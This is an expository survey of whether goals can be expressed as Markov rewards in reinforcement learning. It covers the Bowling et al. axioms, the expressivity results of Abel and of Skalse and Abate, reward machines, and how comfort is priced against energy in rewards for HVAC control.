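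The hypothesis can be called true for every goal that satisfies the four axioms, because Sutton's sentence does not require a reward to depend only on the latest step. But computing a reward that depends on earlier steps requires keeping track of them. Suppose the robot's goal is to visit as many different offices as possible. It earns 1 the first time it enters office 12 and 0 after that, so the robot or its designer must keep a list of offices already visited. For 40 offices, there are about a trillion possible lists. Other goals may require a record of everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or designer with limited computing power may be unable to calculate the reward.

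Writing down this reward can also take as much work as writing down the goal. With ten kinds of step, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps, and each can have a utility unrelated to the others. A Markov reward function would need only ten reward values and ten discount factors. Bowling and colleagues therefore looked for a further axiom that would guarantee a Markov reward.

### Temporal γ-indifference

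Their axiom concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different futures. Write t·A for the step t followed by a history drawn from the gamble A. The intended condition is that inserting t before both A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t):

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

The factor may depend on t but not on A or B. In this form the condition refers to utilities, whereas an axiom should refer only to preferences. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + γ(t) solves this problem:

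[u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B)] / [1 + γ(t)] = [u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)] / [1 + γ(t)]

On each side, the weights 1/[1 + γ(t)] and γ(t)/[1 + γ(t)] add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Each side is the expected utility of a gamble, and equal expected utilities mean indifference. Bowling and colleagues call the resulting axiom temporal γ-indifference. For all gambles A and B and every step t,

[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A

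with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

When γ(t) is 1, all the probabilities in the axiom are one half. Let t be a day of waiting at an airport, A a week at the beach and B a week at work. In the first coin toss, heads means waiting and then going to the beach, and tails means going straight to work. In the second, heads means waiting and then going to work, and tails means going straight to the beach. Both tosses give an even chance of the beach and an even chance of the wait. A person who satisfies the axiom with γ(t) = 1 doesn't care which week the wait delays, however much they prefer the beach.

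The same check works with a discount. Suppose that u(A) = 10, u(B) = 4, r(t) = 2 and γ(t) = 0.5. When t comes first, the two futures are worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 and 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, so the difference between them shrinks from 6 to 3. The probabilities in the axiom are 2/3 and 1/3, so the left-hand gamble is worth (2/3) × 7 + (1/3) × 4 = 6 and the right-hand gamble is worth (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 10 = 6.

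The Markov reward theorem states that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function, with a utility of 0 for the empty history, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for some reward r(t) and some discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The proof is short. The four older axioms provide a utility function, and subtracting a constant gives the empty history a utility of 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the one-step history t. Putting h for A and the empty history for B in temporal γ-indifference then gives the equation directly. For the converse, anyone who starts from the equation can reverse the derivation above and arrive at the axiom.

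Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is the sum in the definition of the hypothesis. The preferences determine the rewards except for their unit of measurement. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding 1 to every reward can change it, because longer histories gain more.

The preferences also determine the discount factor. In the earlier example of a risky short route and a safe long one, a programmer's choice of γ decided which route was better. Under the theorem, the designer's attitude to those routes comes first and γ has to match it. Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that recovers both numbers by ranking histories and finding break-even probabilities. If t has a reward other than 0, comparing one t with two in a row is enough:

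γ(t) = u(t·t)/r(t) − 1

With the numbers above, two steps of t are worth 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and 3/2 − 1 = 0.5.

The algorithm is efficient relative to the number of kinds of step, but that number can be huge. A robot with ten possible observations and five actions has 50 kinds of step, and the designer has to place about 100 histories on the scale. A camera with 100 black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible observations. No designer could answer questions about each one, so in practice the reward has to come from a rule that covers many cases.

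### One number or two

The theorem gives a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) for each step, but the reward hypothesis includes only a reward. Bowling and colleagues consider sending the agent both numbers, but choose instead to have the designer discount each reward before sending it. If a step has a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.5, and the agent takes it three times in a row, the designer sends 2, then 1, then 0.5.

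This keeps the reward a single number, but the agent may observe the same thing and take the same action three times and receive three different rewards, so the signal is no longer Markov from its point of view. To compute the right reward, the designer must track the product of all earlier discount factors, though not the whole history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh draw a less favorable conclusion from a similar result. They found that even when preferences about the future never depend on the past, a plain sum of rewards may be unable to express them unless each step also has a multiplier.

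### Earlier axioms and a later correction

Silviu Pitis was the first researcher to apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to reinforcement learning in this way. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), he ranked "prospects", each consisting of a starting state and a policy. His most important addition was dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank its plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action. A person violates this requirement if they plan in the morning to work in the evening, then change the plan right after lunch although nothing new has happened. From these axioms, Pitis derived an equation of the same form as the one in the Markov reward theorem, with a reward and a multiplier for each state and action.

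Pitis argued against using one fixed discount factor, γ, for everything. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path, and can jump down but not climb up. Pitis assigned utilities of 50, 0 and 100 to staying on the high, middle and low paths, and further utilities to routes that include jumps. With γ fixed at 0.9, rewards that match the utilities of the high path and the routes with jumps give the middle path a value of −20 and the low path −30, reversing their order. Pitis proved that this reversal occurs at every fixed γ below 1, even though his utilities satisfy all of his axioms.

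He also proved that for any fixed γ below 1, there is exactly one reward function under which the best policy stays the best and keeps its correct value. The errors affect only the ranking of worse policies. A designer who was certain that the agent would find the best policy could therefore ignore these errors, but few designers can be certain of that.

Pitis allowed a multiplier above 1, as long as rewards are still discounted in the long run. For example, booking an outdoor wedding makes the weather on that day matter more. Some economists had argued that a multiplier can never exceed 1, because repeating the same step forever would then make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replied that the repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player can't keep repeating the same opening pawn move. Bowling and colleagues nevertheless keep the multiplier γ(t) at or below 1.

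Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replaced the prospects with histories and needed only one axiom beyond the usual four, which they called memorylessness. Under this axiom, A ⪰ B if and only if t·A ⪰ t·B, so past events never change which future is better. They then studied two stronger conditions, additivity and path-obliviousness. Under additivity, the total is a plain sum, so an agent can improve one part of a history without considering the rest. Path-obliviousness applies where only the final state matters, as in chess, but not in figure skating, where judges score the whole performance.

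| Condition added to the four older axioms | Utility | Preferences it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 | The past changes which future is better |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 | Also: a step makes later events matter more |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | Also: a step makes later events matter less |
| Path-obliviousness | Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) | Also: the route to the last state matters |

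The last row has the same form as those bonuses, apart from discounting, but here the difference in potentials is the whole goal rather than an addition to it.

Temporal γ-indifference becomes equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any number above 0. Bowling and colleagues' statement of this equivalence also allows 0, where it fails. Suppose that t is the final whistle of a match and nothing afterwards affects the result. A fan who prefers a goal to a missed shot is indifferent between the two after the whistle, but memorylessness would require the same preference as before. Bowling and colleagues' proof covers only values above 0, and their main theorem does not depend on the equivalence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) repairs the equivalence by adding an explicit exception for such final events to memorylessness. It also covers the case without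 continuity, where a single number may not be enough and the reward becomes an ordered list of numbers.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts temporal γ-indifference to a single fixed discount and to preferences over returns. If preferences satisfy the older axioms, and the utility of a zero return is set to zero, the adapted condition holds exactly when multiplying any return by γ multiplies its utility by the same constant factor. For example, suppose γ is 0.81 and the utility of a positive return is its square root. Multiplying the return by γ then always multiplies its utility by 0.9, so the condition holds. It fails for a utility that levels off toward a maximum, because multiplying a very large return by γ barely changes its utility.

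### Confirmation or restriction

In their conference slides, Bowling and colleagues describe their result as "specifying the implicit requirements on goals needed for the hypothesis to hold". That description is accurate, but the result does not confirm the hypothesis. The theorem turns the hypothesis into the claim that everything people mean by goals satisfies five axioms, which is more precise and easier to dispute. Someone who dismissed each exception as not really a goal would make the hypothesis true by definition, and a designer could no longer use it to learn which goals a reward can express.

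Some of the five axioms are also easier to defend as requirements of rationality than others. One can seriously argue that a person with cyclical preferences has made a mistake, but it is much harder to argue this about someone who violates temporal γ-indifference, for example by wanting a different lunch from yesterday's. That preference is sensible even though it depends on the past, and a reward can express it if the designer's record of each day includes the previous lunch. The axiom is best understood as a condition on how much information the latest step must contain, so whether a goal meets it can depend on how the designer describes a step.

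A more familiar objection is that people do not behave as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory describes. In a 1979 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second means that 0.2 × u(4,000) is greater than 0.25 × u(3,000), and multiplying both sides by four makes 0.8 × u(4,000) greater than u(3,000). No utility function fits both preferences, because together they violate independence.

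Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behavior that results from pursuing it, since a chess player who blunders still wants to win. They add that their results assume every goal has a rational expression. The reply works for people who regard one of their choices as a mistake once they have seen the arithmetic, but not for those who understand the arithmetic and stand by both choices, perhaps because they value certainty itself. A defender of the hypothesis could describe the outcomes more finely and count "nothing, after refusing a certain 3,000" as worse than plain nothing, which may well be how these people see it. But if a defender may add any detail to an outcome after seeing a choice, no choice could violate independence.

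The distinction between goals and behavior is of limited help to a designer. Bowling and colleagues' algorithm starts from preferences that already satisfy the axioms, but designers have only their own answers to questions about what they would prefer. If those answers conflict, no reward can match all of them, and someone has to decide which to discard. Pitis likewise conceded in his 2019 paper that people had no obvious way to express preferences over his prospects.

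Some critics accept the theorem but look for goals it does not cover. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the hypothesis as settled on its own terms, but argues that evolution involves a different kind of goal-directedness. A bacterium swims toward food and regulates its acidity in service of a more basic goal, surviving long enough to replicate. The paper argues that the reward hypothesis faces separate difficulties with both kinds of goal. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on whether evolution has goals in the sense of ranking some histories above others. If it does not, the theorem does not apply to it, and the disagreement is about how to use the word "goal".

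Abel, who helped prove the theorem, has since given it a modest role. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preference ranking. They list eleven languages for expressing goals and rate eight as more expressive than Markov rewards. One of the eight is satisficing, which means looking for a good enough result instead of the best one. They leave open which axioms a goal should satisfy.

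Many widely used learning algorithms maximize the expected sum of rewards plus a bonus for keeping several actions likely, which helps the agent explore. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that this bonus conflicts with independence. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0. A common rule called softmax gives higher-valued actions a higher probability, and at one standard setting it picks the better action about 73% of the time. By independence, that mixture is worth 0.73. With the bonus, the algorithm values it at about 1.31, more than the better action is worth.

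Pitis resolves the conflict by applying the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own choices, and by letting the agent value having options. From further axioms about the agent's choices, he derives the softmax rule and the exact size of the bonus. One of these axioms requires the relative probability of two actions to depend only on the difference between their values, whatever other actions are available. Pitis accepts that this is unsuitable when some actions are near-duplicates. For example, a robot with two equally good doors to the kitchen and one to the canteen would choose the kitchen more often merely because it has more doors.

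## Goals that no reward on the current state can express

A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, so it can depend on earlier events only if the current state records them. In practice, people often decide what the state contains before they choose a reward. A robot's state, for example, may be only its position on a map. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can still express with a Markov reward when the state is fixed.

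### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who will maximize whatever reward she gives him. Alice knows how the environment works, but she can tell Bob about the task only through the reward. The reward expresses the task if the values of Bob's policies, measured from his starting state, fit what Alice wants.

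Alice could define the task as a single best policy, but that wouldn't say how the other policies compare. In a small grid that contains a goal and a fire, a robot that never moves and a robot that walks into the fire both fail to reach the goal, and Alice may care very much which of these happens. Abel and colleagues therefore study three richer definitions: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies that can leave some of them unranked, and an ordering of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. An ordering of trajectories can express a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty.

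The definition of a task as a set of acceptable policies has a strict and a loose version. In the strict version, all acceptable policies must have the same value and all others a lower one. In the loose version, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. Abel and colleagues proved that, under each of the three definitions, there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

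### One pen of each color

Their central example has only two states and two actions. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between offices A and B and leaves a red or blue pen at each visit. Alice wants one pen of each color per round and doesn't care which office gets which. The state is the office the robot is in, so a policy assigns one color to each office. Alice accepts red–blue and blue–red but not red–red or blue–blue.

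Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. One policy leaves a red pen in A and the other leaves a blue pen, so both colors must be best actions in A. For the same reason, both must be best actions in B. The value of an action in A is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing optimally from B, and that discounted value is the same under every optimal policy. The robot can therefore combine any best action in A with any best action in B, which makes red–red and blue–blue optimal too.

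The loose version fails as well. The value of each policy is the sum of one amount for the pens in A and another for the pens in B, so

V(red–blue) + V(blue–red) = V(red–red) + V(blue–blue)

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. The loose version helps with some other tasks. If Alice accepts everything except blue–blue, a reward of 1 for each red pen gives blue–blue the lowest value, although the three acceptable policies have different values.

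*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the general rule. A Markov reward can make a set of policies exactly the optimal ones if and only if the set consists of all policies that choose only from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. The goal "always move in the same direction" doesn't meet this condition. On a grid, the acceptable policies are to go always north, always south, always east or always west, so every direction would have to be allowed in every cell, and a policy that keeps turning would also be optimal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, an online summary by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) of their study, uses the task of going all the way around a grid clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going.

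The rule also excludes goals that require randomness. Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If that policy is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too.

In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, Alice accepts only one policy, but it differs from an unacceptable policy only in what it does in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, because they always produce the same rewards and so have the same value. According to Bowling and colleagues, the pen task violates temporal γ-indifference, because leaving a red pen in A reverses which color is better in B. The task with the unreachable state violates no axiom, but it conflicts with their assumption that policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories. That assumption is reasonable when Alice is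 certain that the robot will never reach the state. If she isn't, she should include a small chance of reaching it in her description of the environment, and a reward can then separate the two policies.

### Finding a reward, or proving that none exists

Abel and colleagues also describe a procedure that takes a task and a known environment and either finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. It first calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, counting later occasions for less in accordance with the discount factor. If ρ(s, a) is this discounted count, the value of the policy is

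V = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

where the sum covers all states and actions. The counts are known and the rewards are unknown, so a requirement that one policy be worth more than another is a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, can solve many such inequalities together. For the strict version, the program requires all acceptable policies to have equal value and to beat the others by at least ε, and then makes ε as large as possible. (The rewards must stay within fixed limits, since doubling them all would double ε.) If the largest ε is above 0, the program has found a reward. If it is 0, no reward expresses the task.

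For the pens, with γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is about 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B, so the value of red–blue is 5.26 × R(A, red) + 4.74 × R(B, blue). If both acceptable policies are worth V, the program requires red–red and blue–blue to be worth at most V − ε each. But red–red and blue–blue together are worth 2V, so ε cannot be above 0.

Comparing the acceptable policies with every other policy quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. With three actions, four states allow 81 policies and twenty states allow about 3.5 billion. Abel and colleagues show that the program needs to check only the neighbors of the acceptable policies, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state at a time until it is optimal. If every acceptable policy is worth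 more than all of these neighbors, no series of improvements can leave the acceptable set, so the optimal policy must be in it. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must therefore pass through one of the neighbors to enter the set. The starting policy is worth no more than that neighbor, so it is worth less than every acceptable policy.

The procedure is fast relative to the length of Alice's list of policies, but the list can be very long. Alice must also know the environment's probabilities and be free to use any numbers as rewards. If she can use only a fixed set, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

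Abel and colleagues tested a reward from this procedure on the grid with the fire, where each move had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, in which the robot aims in a safe direction when it is next to the fire and waits for a slip to carry it forward. A standard learning algorithm soon found one of these policies with the new reward, but it learned somewhat different behavior with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The procedure worked in this test, but Alice had to know the right policies beforehand, so the reward saved her little work.

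### How often tasks fail

To find out whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues ran the procedure on 200 random tasks for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each task had two acceptable policies. They varied these four settings, as well as the randomness of the environment and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

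In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the number of acceptable policies rose and, most clearly, as those policies became more different from one another. More tasks were expressible in the loose version than in the strict one.

Skalse and Abate's rule explains the effect of differences between policies. If two policies differ in more than one state, they can't be the only optimal ones, because some mixture of them is optimal too. For each of the 81 policies in the default environment, 8 others differ from it in only one state. If every policy visits all four states, a random pair therefore has an 8 in 80 chance, or 10%, of being expressible in the strict version.

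Real designers do not choose acceptable policies at random, and the policies they accept usually share a purpose. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they used. Their experiment is good evidence that failures do not require a contrived task, but it can't show how often people's actual goals are inexpressible.

### One task in two buildings

A reward that expresses a task in one environment may not do so in another. In an example based on Abel and colleagues' proof, a robot starts in a hallway and enters room 1 or room 2 at random. Each room has a green and a red button, and Alice wants the robot to press green in room 1 and red in room 2. In one building, green keeps the robot where it is and red sends it to the other room. A robot that does what Alice wants ends up in room 1, so a reward of 1 for being there and −1 for being in room 2 expresses the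 task. In another building, the buttons have the opposite effects. The same behavior then ends in room 2, so the rewards must be swapped. No single pair of rewards for the two rooms works in both buildings.

This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If Alice could reward actions, she could give 1 for each correct button, which would work in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards on actions but do not prove it. If Alice has a list of all the buildings where the robot might work, she can put their constraints into one linear program and find a reward that works in all of them, if one exists, but she often wants the robot to learn in places she knows little about.

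### Goals about what could happen

Skalse and Abate found a type of goal for which rewards on actions are not enough either. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which a robot can obey without ever going back. They call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

A robot might walk through a door that opens from both sides in one building but locks behind it in another. An ordinary reward gives the same number for this step in both buildings, but the step obeys the instruction only in the first. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in one particular environment, because the designer can work out what is possible there and build that into the reward. If the task depends on what is possible, no ordinary reward expresses it in every environment.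 To write the reward for one building, Alice would have to list every state from which the robot can get back. She would need a map to do this, but she was using a reward partly so that the robot could explore places without one.

Such goals have practical uses. A simulation may underestimate the risk of an accident, so a robot trained in it will be safer if it learns to avoid states close to an accident as well as accidents themselves. Many proposals to stop agents from causing unwanted side effects also concern what remains possible after an action.

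An agent can still learn a modal task if its reward can depend on its own estimates. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent learns both its main task and how well it could return to the start from each state. It receives no reward for the main task in states from which it estimates that it could not return. They did not implement the method, and they worry that an agent busy with its main task might explore too little to learn where it could return. Alice could instead call the robot back at random times and reward it for arriving. The reward could then measure the robot's ability to return, but the calls would interrupt its work and penalize a robot that could return but had not yet learned how.

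### Goals that avoid risk

An agent that maximizes its expected return will prefer a 50% chance of a return of 11 to a certain return of 5. Skalse and Abate note that a designer may reasonably prefer the certain 5. Economists usually model such caution by applying a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, to the total return. With the square root, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

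Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is, no other Markov reward has a return that already includes this caution. In that case, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, each return is the other multiplied by a positive number, with a constant added, and this change does not make an agent more cautious.

Their proof uses trajectories with only two kinds of step. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, the timing of the steps can split the total discounted weight between the two kinds in any proportion, much as a string of binary digits can represent any fraction. Two reward functions that rank all such trajectories in the same order must therefore agree exactly on how much of one kind of step makes up for another, so they can differ only in their unit and zero point.

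If the robot has already earned 100 when it faces the choice, the certain 5 gives √105, or about 10.25, and the gamble gives an average of about 10.27, so it should now gamble. So the right choice depends on past earnings. A Markov reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so if the state does not include past earnings, no Markov reward can produce both choices.

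The theorem compares all conceivable trajectories, including some that are impossible in a given environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a cautious reward can exist in a tree-shaped environment, where the robot can reach each state in only one way, so the whole past can be inferred from the current state. They object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write such a reward, and that the same reward would lead to different behavior in other environments.

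### Adding a memory

These theorems show that a designer cannot express some goals with a reward on the current state. The usual response is to add the missing information to the state. The reward hypothesis permits this, so the theorems do not refute it.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) describe a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and has not yet received it. A reward on the state can express this goal if the state includes one more yes-or-no entry, for whether a request is open. For the pens, the state can include the color the robot last left in A, and the reward can be 1 whenever the pen in B has the other color. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) resolved the two-state example in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* by constructing a richer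 state. For the cautious robot, the state can include the running total, and each reward can be the change in its square root. Going from 100 to 105 then earns about 0.25, and without discounting the rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

A reward machine is a systematic way to add such a memory. It has a finite number of states, moves between them when certain events occur, and gives rewards that depend on its current state. The machine for the coffee robot has two states, "request open" and "no request open". A request switches it to "request open". A delivery in that state earns a reward of 1 and switches it back, while a delivery when no request is open earns nothing. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) explains that the reward becomes Markov when the agent's state combines the machine's state with the environment's.

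*Detecting Hidden Triggers* is about converting a history-dependent reward into a Markov one in this way. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on the problem, presents an algorithm that automatically builds the enlarged decision process from a formal description of the reward.

Each yes-or-no entry in a memory can double the number of states, as with the list of visited offices, and the agent has to learn what to do in all of them. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) constructs the smallest equivalent process, but notes that the reward still arrives only when the whole required sequence is complete. The paper suggests rewarding partial progress, which brings back the problem of choosing bonuses that don't change the goal.

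Someone also has to know what to record. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023) describes two options. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, can learn what to keep, but it needs a lot of data and is hard to tune. A designer can instead add entries by hand, such as whether the agent has picked up the keys to a door, but this requires knowledge of the task. Gaon and Brafman let the agent learn from experience what to remember by combining standard learning algorithms with methods for learning automata. They prove that some of these combinations reach an optimal policy in the limit, but not that they reach it in a reasonable time.

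Enlarging the state also creates new policies. Once the pen robot can use its memory, it can leave red–blue in one round and blue–red in the next. Alice's original list did not include this policy, so she must decide whether to accept it.

Some goals still cannot be expressed when the state includes a record of the past. An agent cannot tell from this record whether an untried door will lock, so the record does not solve the problem of modal goals in unknown buildings. Adding the record also cannot make randomizing the only optimal choice, because the enlarged process still has an optimal policy that never randomizes.

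Goals that violate independence are more complicated. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. The goal is a high average total with a penalty for variance, which measures how widely the totals spread. If the penalty is three times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 0.75, because the total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number scores 1, because the total is always 1. This better policy has to remember the first number, and Bowling and colleagues conclude that a richer state solves the problem.

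That is true if Alice only wants the best policy to rank first. She also prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, yet she prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 1 or 2. Mixing both certain options with the same chance of 1 reverses her preference, which violates independence. No expected sum of rewards can reproduce that ranking, however much information the state includes.

### What counts as the task

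Even the pen robot without a memory gives very different answers depending on how Alice defines her task. It has four policies, and simple counting shows how many of the possible tasks a Markov reward can express:

| What Alice specifies | Possible tasks | Expressible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One best policy | 4 | 4 |
| A set of acceptable policies, strict version | 15 | 9 |
| A set of acceptable policies, loose version | 15 | 13 |
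| A full ranking without ties | 24 | 8 |

The first row holds in any environment, since a designer can always reward the prescribed action in each state. Skalse and Abate consider this definition of a task too weak, because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy. A full ranking, however, requires Alice to rank billions of policies that no training run will produce. In practice, she only needs a reward that correctly ranks the policies the agent is likely to learn. Those policies depend on the learning algorithm, which none of these theorems takes into account.

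A reward can still produce the behavior a designer wants when it can't fully express her goal. Alice could give the robot 1 for each red pen in A and 1 for each blue pen in B. The only optimal policy is then red–blue, which delivers what she wanted in every round. She likes blue–red just as much, but the reward gives it 0, less than red–red. This error matters only if the robot stops learning before it finds the best policy. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer can lose in general by replacing an inexpressible goal with a Markov reward that approximates it.

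## Climate control: pricing comfort against energy

Littman told his students that the reward for winning a game is easy to define, and used a car's air conditioning as a harder case. The fuel it uses has a price but the passengers' comfort does not, and according to Bochman, Littman added that each passenger may prefer something different. The thermometer reading is part of the latest step, so a Markov reward can depend on it without any record of the past, but the difficulty is deciding what the reward values should be.

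### A price per degree-hour

Researchers usually write the reward for one step of heating or cooling as

reward = −(cost of energy) − λ × discomfort

The simplest measure of discomfort is the number of degrees by which the temperature differs from a comfortable one, multiplied by the time in hours. Its unit is the degree-hour, or kelvin-hour. Since the first term is in dollars, the second must be too, so λ is a price in dollars per degree-hour. Many designers give energy and comfort weights without units. These weights still set a price, because their ratio selects a point on the trade-off, as the review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out. Combining several measures into one number like this is called scalarization.

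Suppose electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and a building can get through a hot hour in three ways:

| Option | Energy | Energy cost | Deviation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 kWh | $2.00 | 0 degrees | 2.00 |
| B | 6 kWh | $1.20 | 1.5 degrees | 1.20 + 1.5λ |
| C | 3 kWh | $0.60 | 4 degrees | 0.60 + 4λ |

Moving from C to B costs $0.60 and avoids 2.5 degree-hours, or $0.24 per degree-hour. Moving from B to A costs another $0.80 and avoids 1.5 degree-hours, or about $0.53 per degree-hour. C is therefore best if λ is below 0.24, B if it is between 0.24 and about 0.53, and A if it is higher. A building manager who picks B has implicitly accepted a price in that middle range.

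With λ at 0.30, the agent picks B. If the price of electricity doubles, both thresholds double and the agent switches to C. This is sensible if a degree-hour is really worth 30 cents to the occupants. But if the designer chose 0.30 by trying values until the building felt right, the new behavior may be a surprise.

### An option that no price selects

Now suppose that B is less efficient. It uses 8.5 kWh, which costs $1.70, and leaves the room 2 degrees too warm. B is cheaper than A only if λ is below 0.15, and cheaper than C only if λ is above 0.55. No λ meets both conditions, so the agent never picks B. Yet neither A nor C beats B on both counts, since A uses more energy and C is less comfortable. (This is an instance of a general limit on weighted sums.)

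The agent's choice is defensible. On average, a building that alternates between A and C uses 6.5 kWh per hour and is 2 degrees too warm. By this measure, it is as comfortable as B and uses 2 kWh less. Anyone who still prefers B must care about each hour, not only the average, perhaps because nobody can work in a room that is 4 degrees too warm and a perfect hour afterwards does not make up for it.

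A designer who agrees can change how the reward measures discomfort. Squaring the deviations counts more heavily against C, but in this example B is still not quite the best option at any price. If the reward instead ignores the first 2 degrees of deviation, B has no discomfort, so it always beats A, and it beats C whenever λ is above 0.55. The designer has to choose the shape of the discomfort curve as well as the price, and the shape can determine which options the agent will ever choose.

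Published rewards penalize discomfort differently. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses no penalty between 20 and 26 °C and a penalty proportional to the deviation outside that band. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark covering thousands of simulated buildings, penalizes the squared difference from a target temperature. Under the first reward, 23 and 26 °C are equally good, and the penalty for being 4 degrees outside the band is four times the penalty for being 1 degree outside it. Under the second, the penalty for being 4 degrees from the target is sixteen times the penalty for being 1 degree from it.

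### Google's reward for office buildings

The Smart Buildings Control Suite contains data from 11 North American buildings and simulators in which agents can practice. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2025), in *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, call its reward "3C", for comfort, cost and carbon. The software's documentation, Google's *Reward Functions*, describes two versions. In the first, every term is an amount of money:

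r = s − u × f − w × g

Here s is the value of the work that the occupants do. The designer assumes that each person produces up to a certain number of dollars per hour while the temperature stays between the heating and cooling setpoints, the lower and upper limits of the comfortable range. Outside that range, productivity falls along an S-shaped curve. The term f is the cost of the electricity and gas used, and g is the carbon emitted, in kilograms, multiplied by a price per kilogram. The factors u and w are weights.

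Suppose 20 people each produce $40 of work per hour, energy costs $10 per hour, and the building emits 30 kg of carbon per hour at a price of $0.10 per kg. With both weights at 1, the reward for a comfortable hour is 800 − 10 − 3 = 787. If the room is so cold that productivity halves, the value of the work, s, falls by $400, so almost any amount of heating is worthwhile. Since all three terms are in dollars, setting the energy weight u to 5 makes a dollar spent on energy count five times as much as a dollar of lost work.

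The second version divides each term by its largest possible value:

r = [u(s − s_max)/s_max − v × f/f_max − w × g/g_max] / (u + v + w)

The result always lies between −1 and 0, where 0 means perfect comfort without any energy use or emissions. For a room that is too cold, Goldfeder and colleagues calculate the comfort term as

h = 1/(1 + e^(−k(T − T_heat + Δ))) − 1

where T is the room temperature, T_heat is the heating setpoint, Δ is the deviation at which half the comfort is gone, and k sets how steep the curve is. If T_heat is 21 °C, Δ is 3 degrees and k is 1, the penalty is about 0.12 at 20 °C, 0.5 at 18 °C and 0.95 at 15 °C. Small deviations cost little, which matches the assumption that people tolerate them. But the penalty also barely changes between 12 and 10 °C, because it is already close to its maximum of 1. An agent whose boiler could not get the room above 12 °C would score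 better by switching the heating off.

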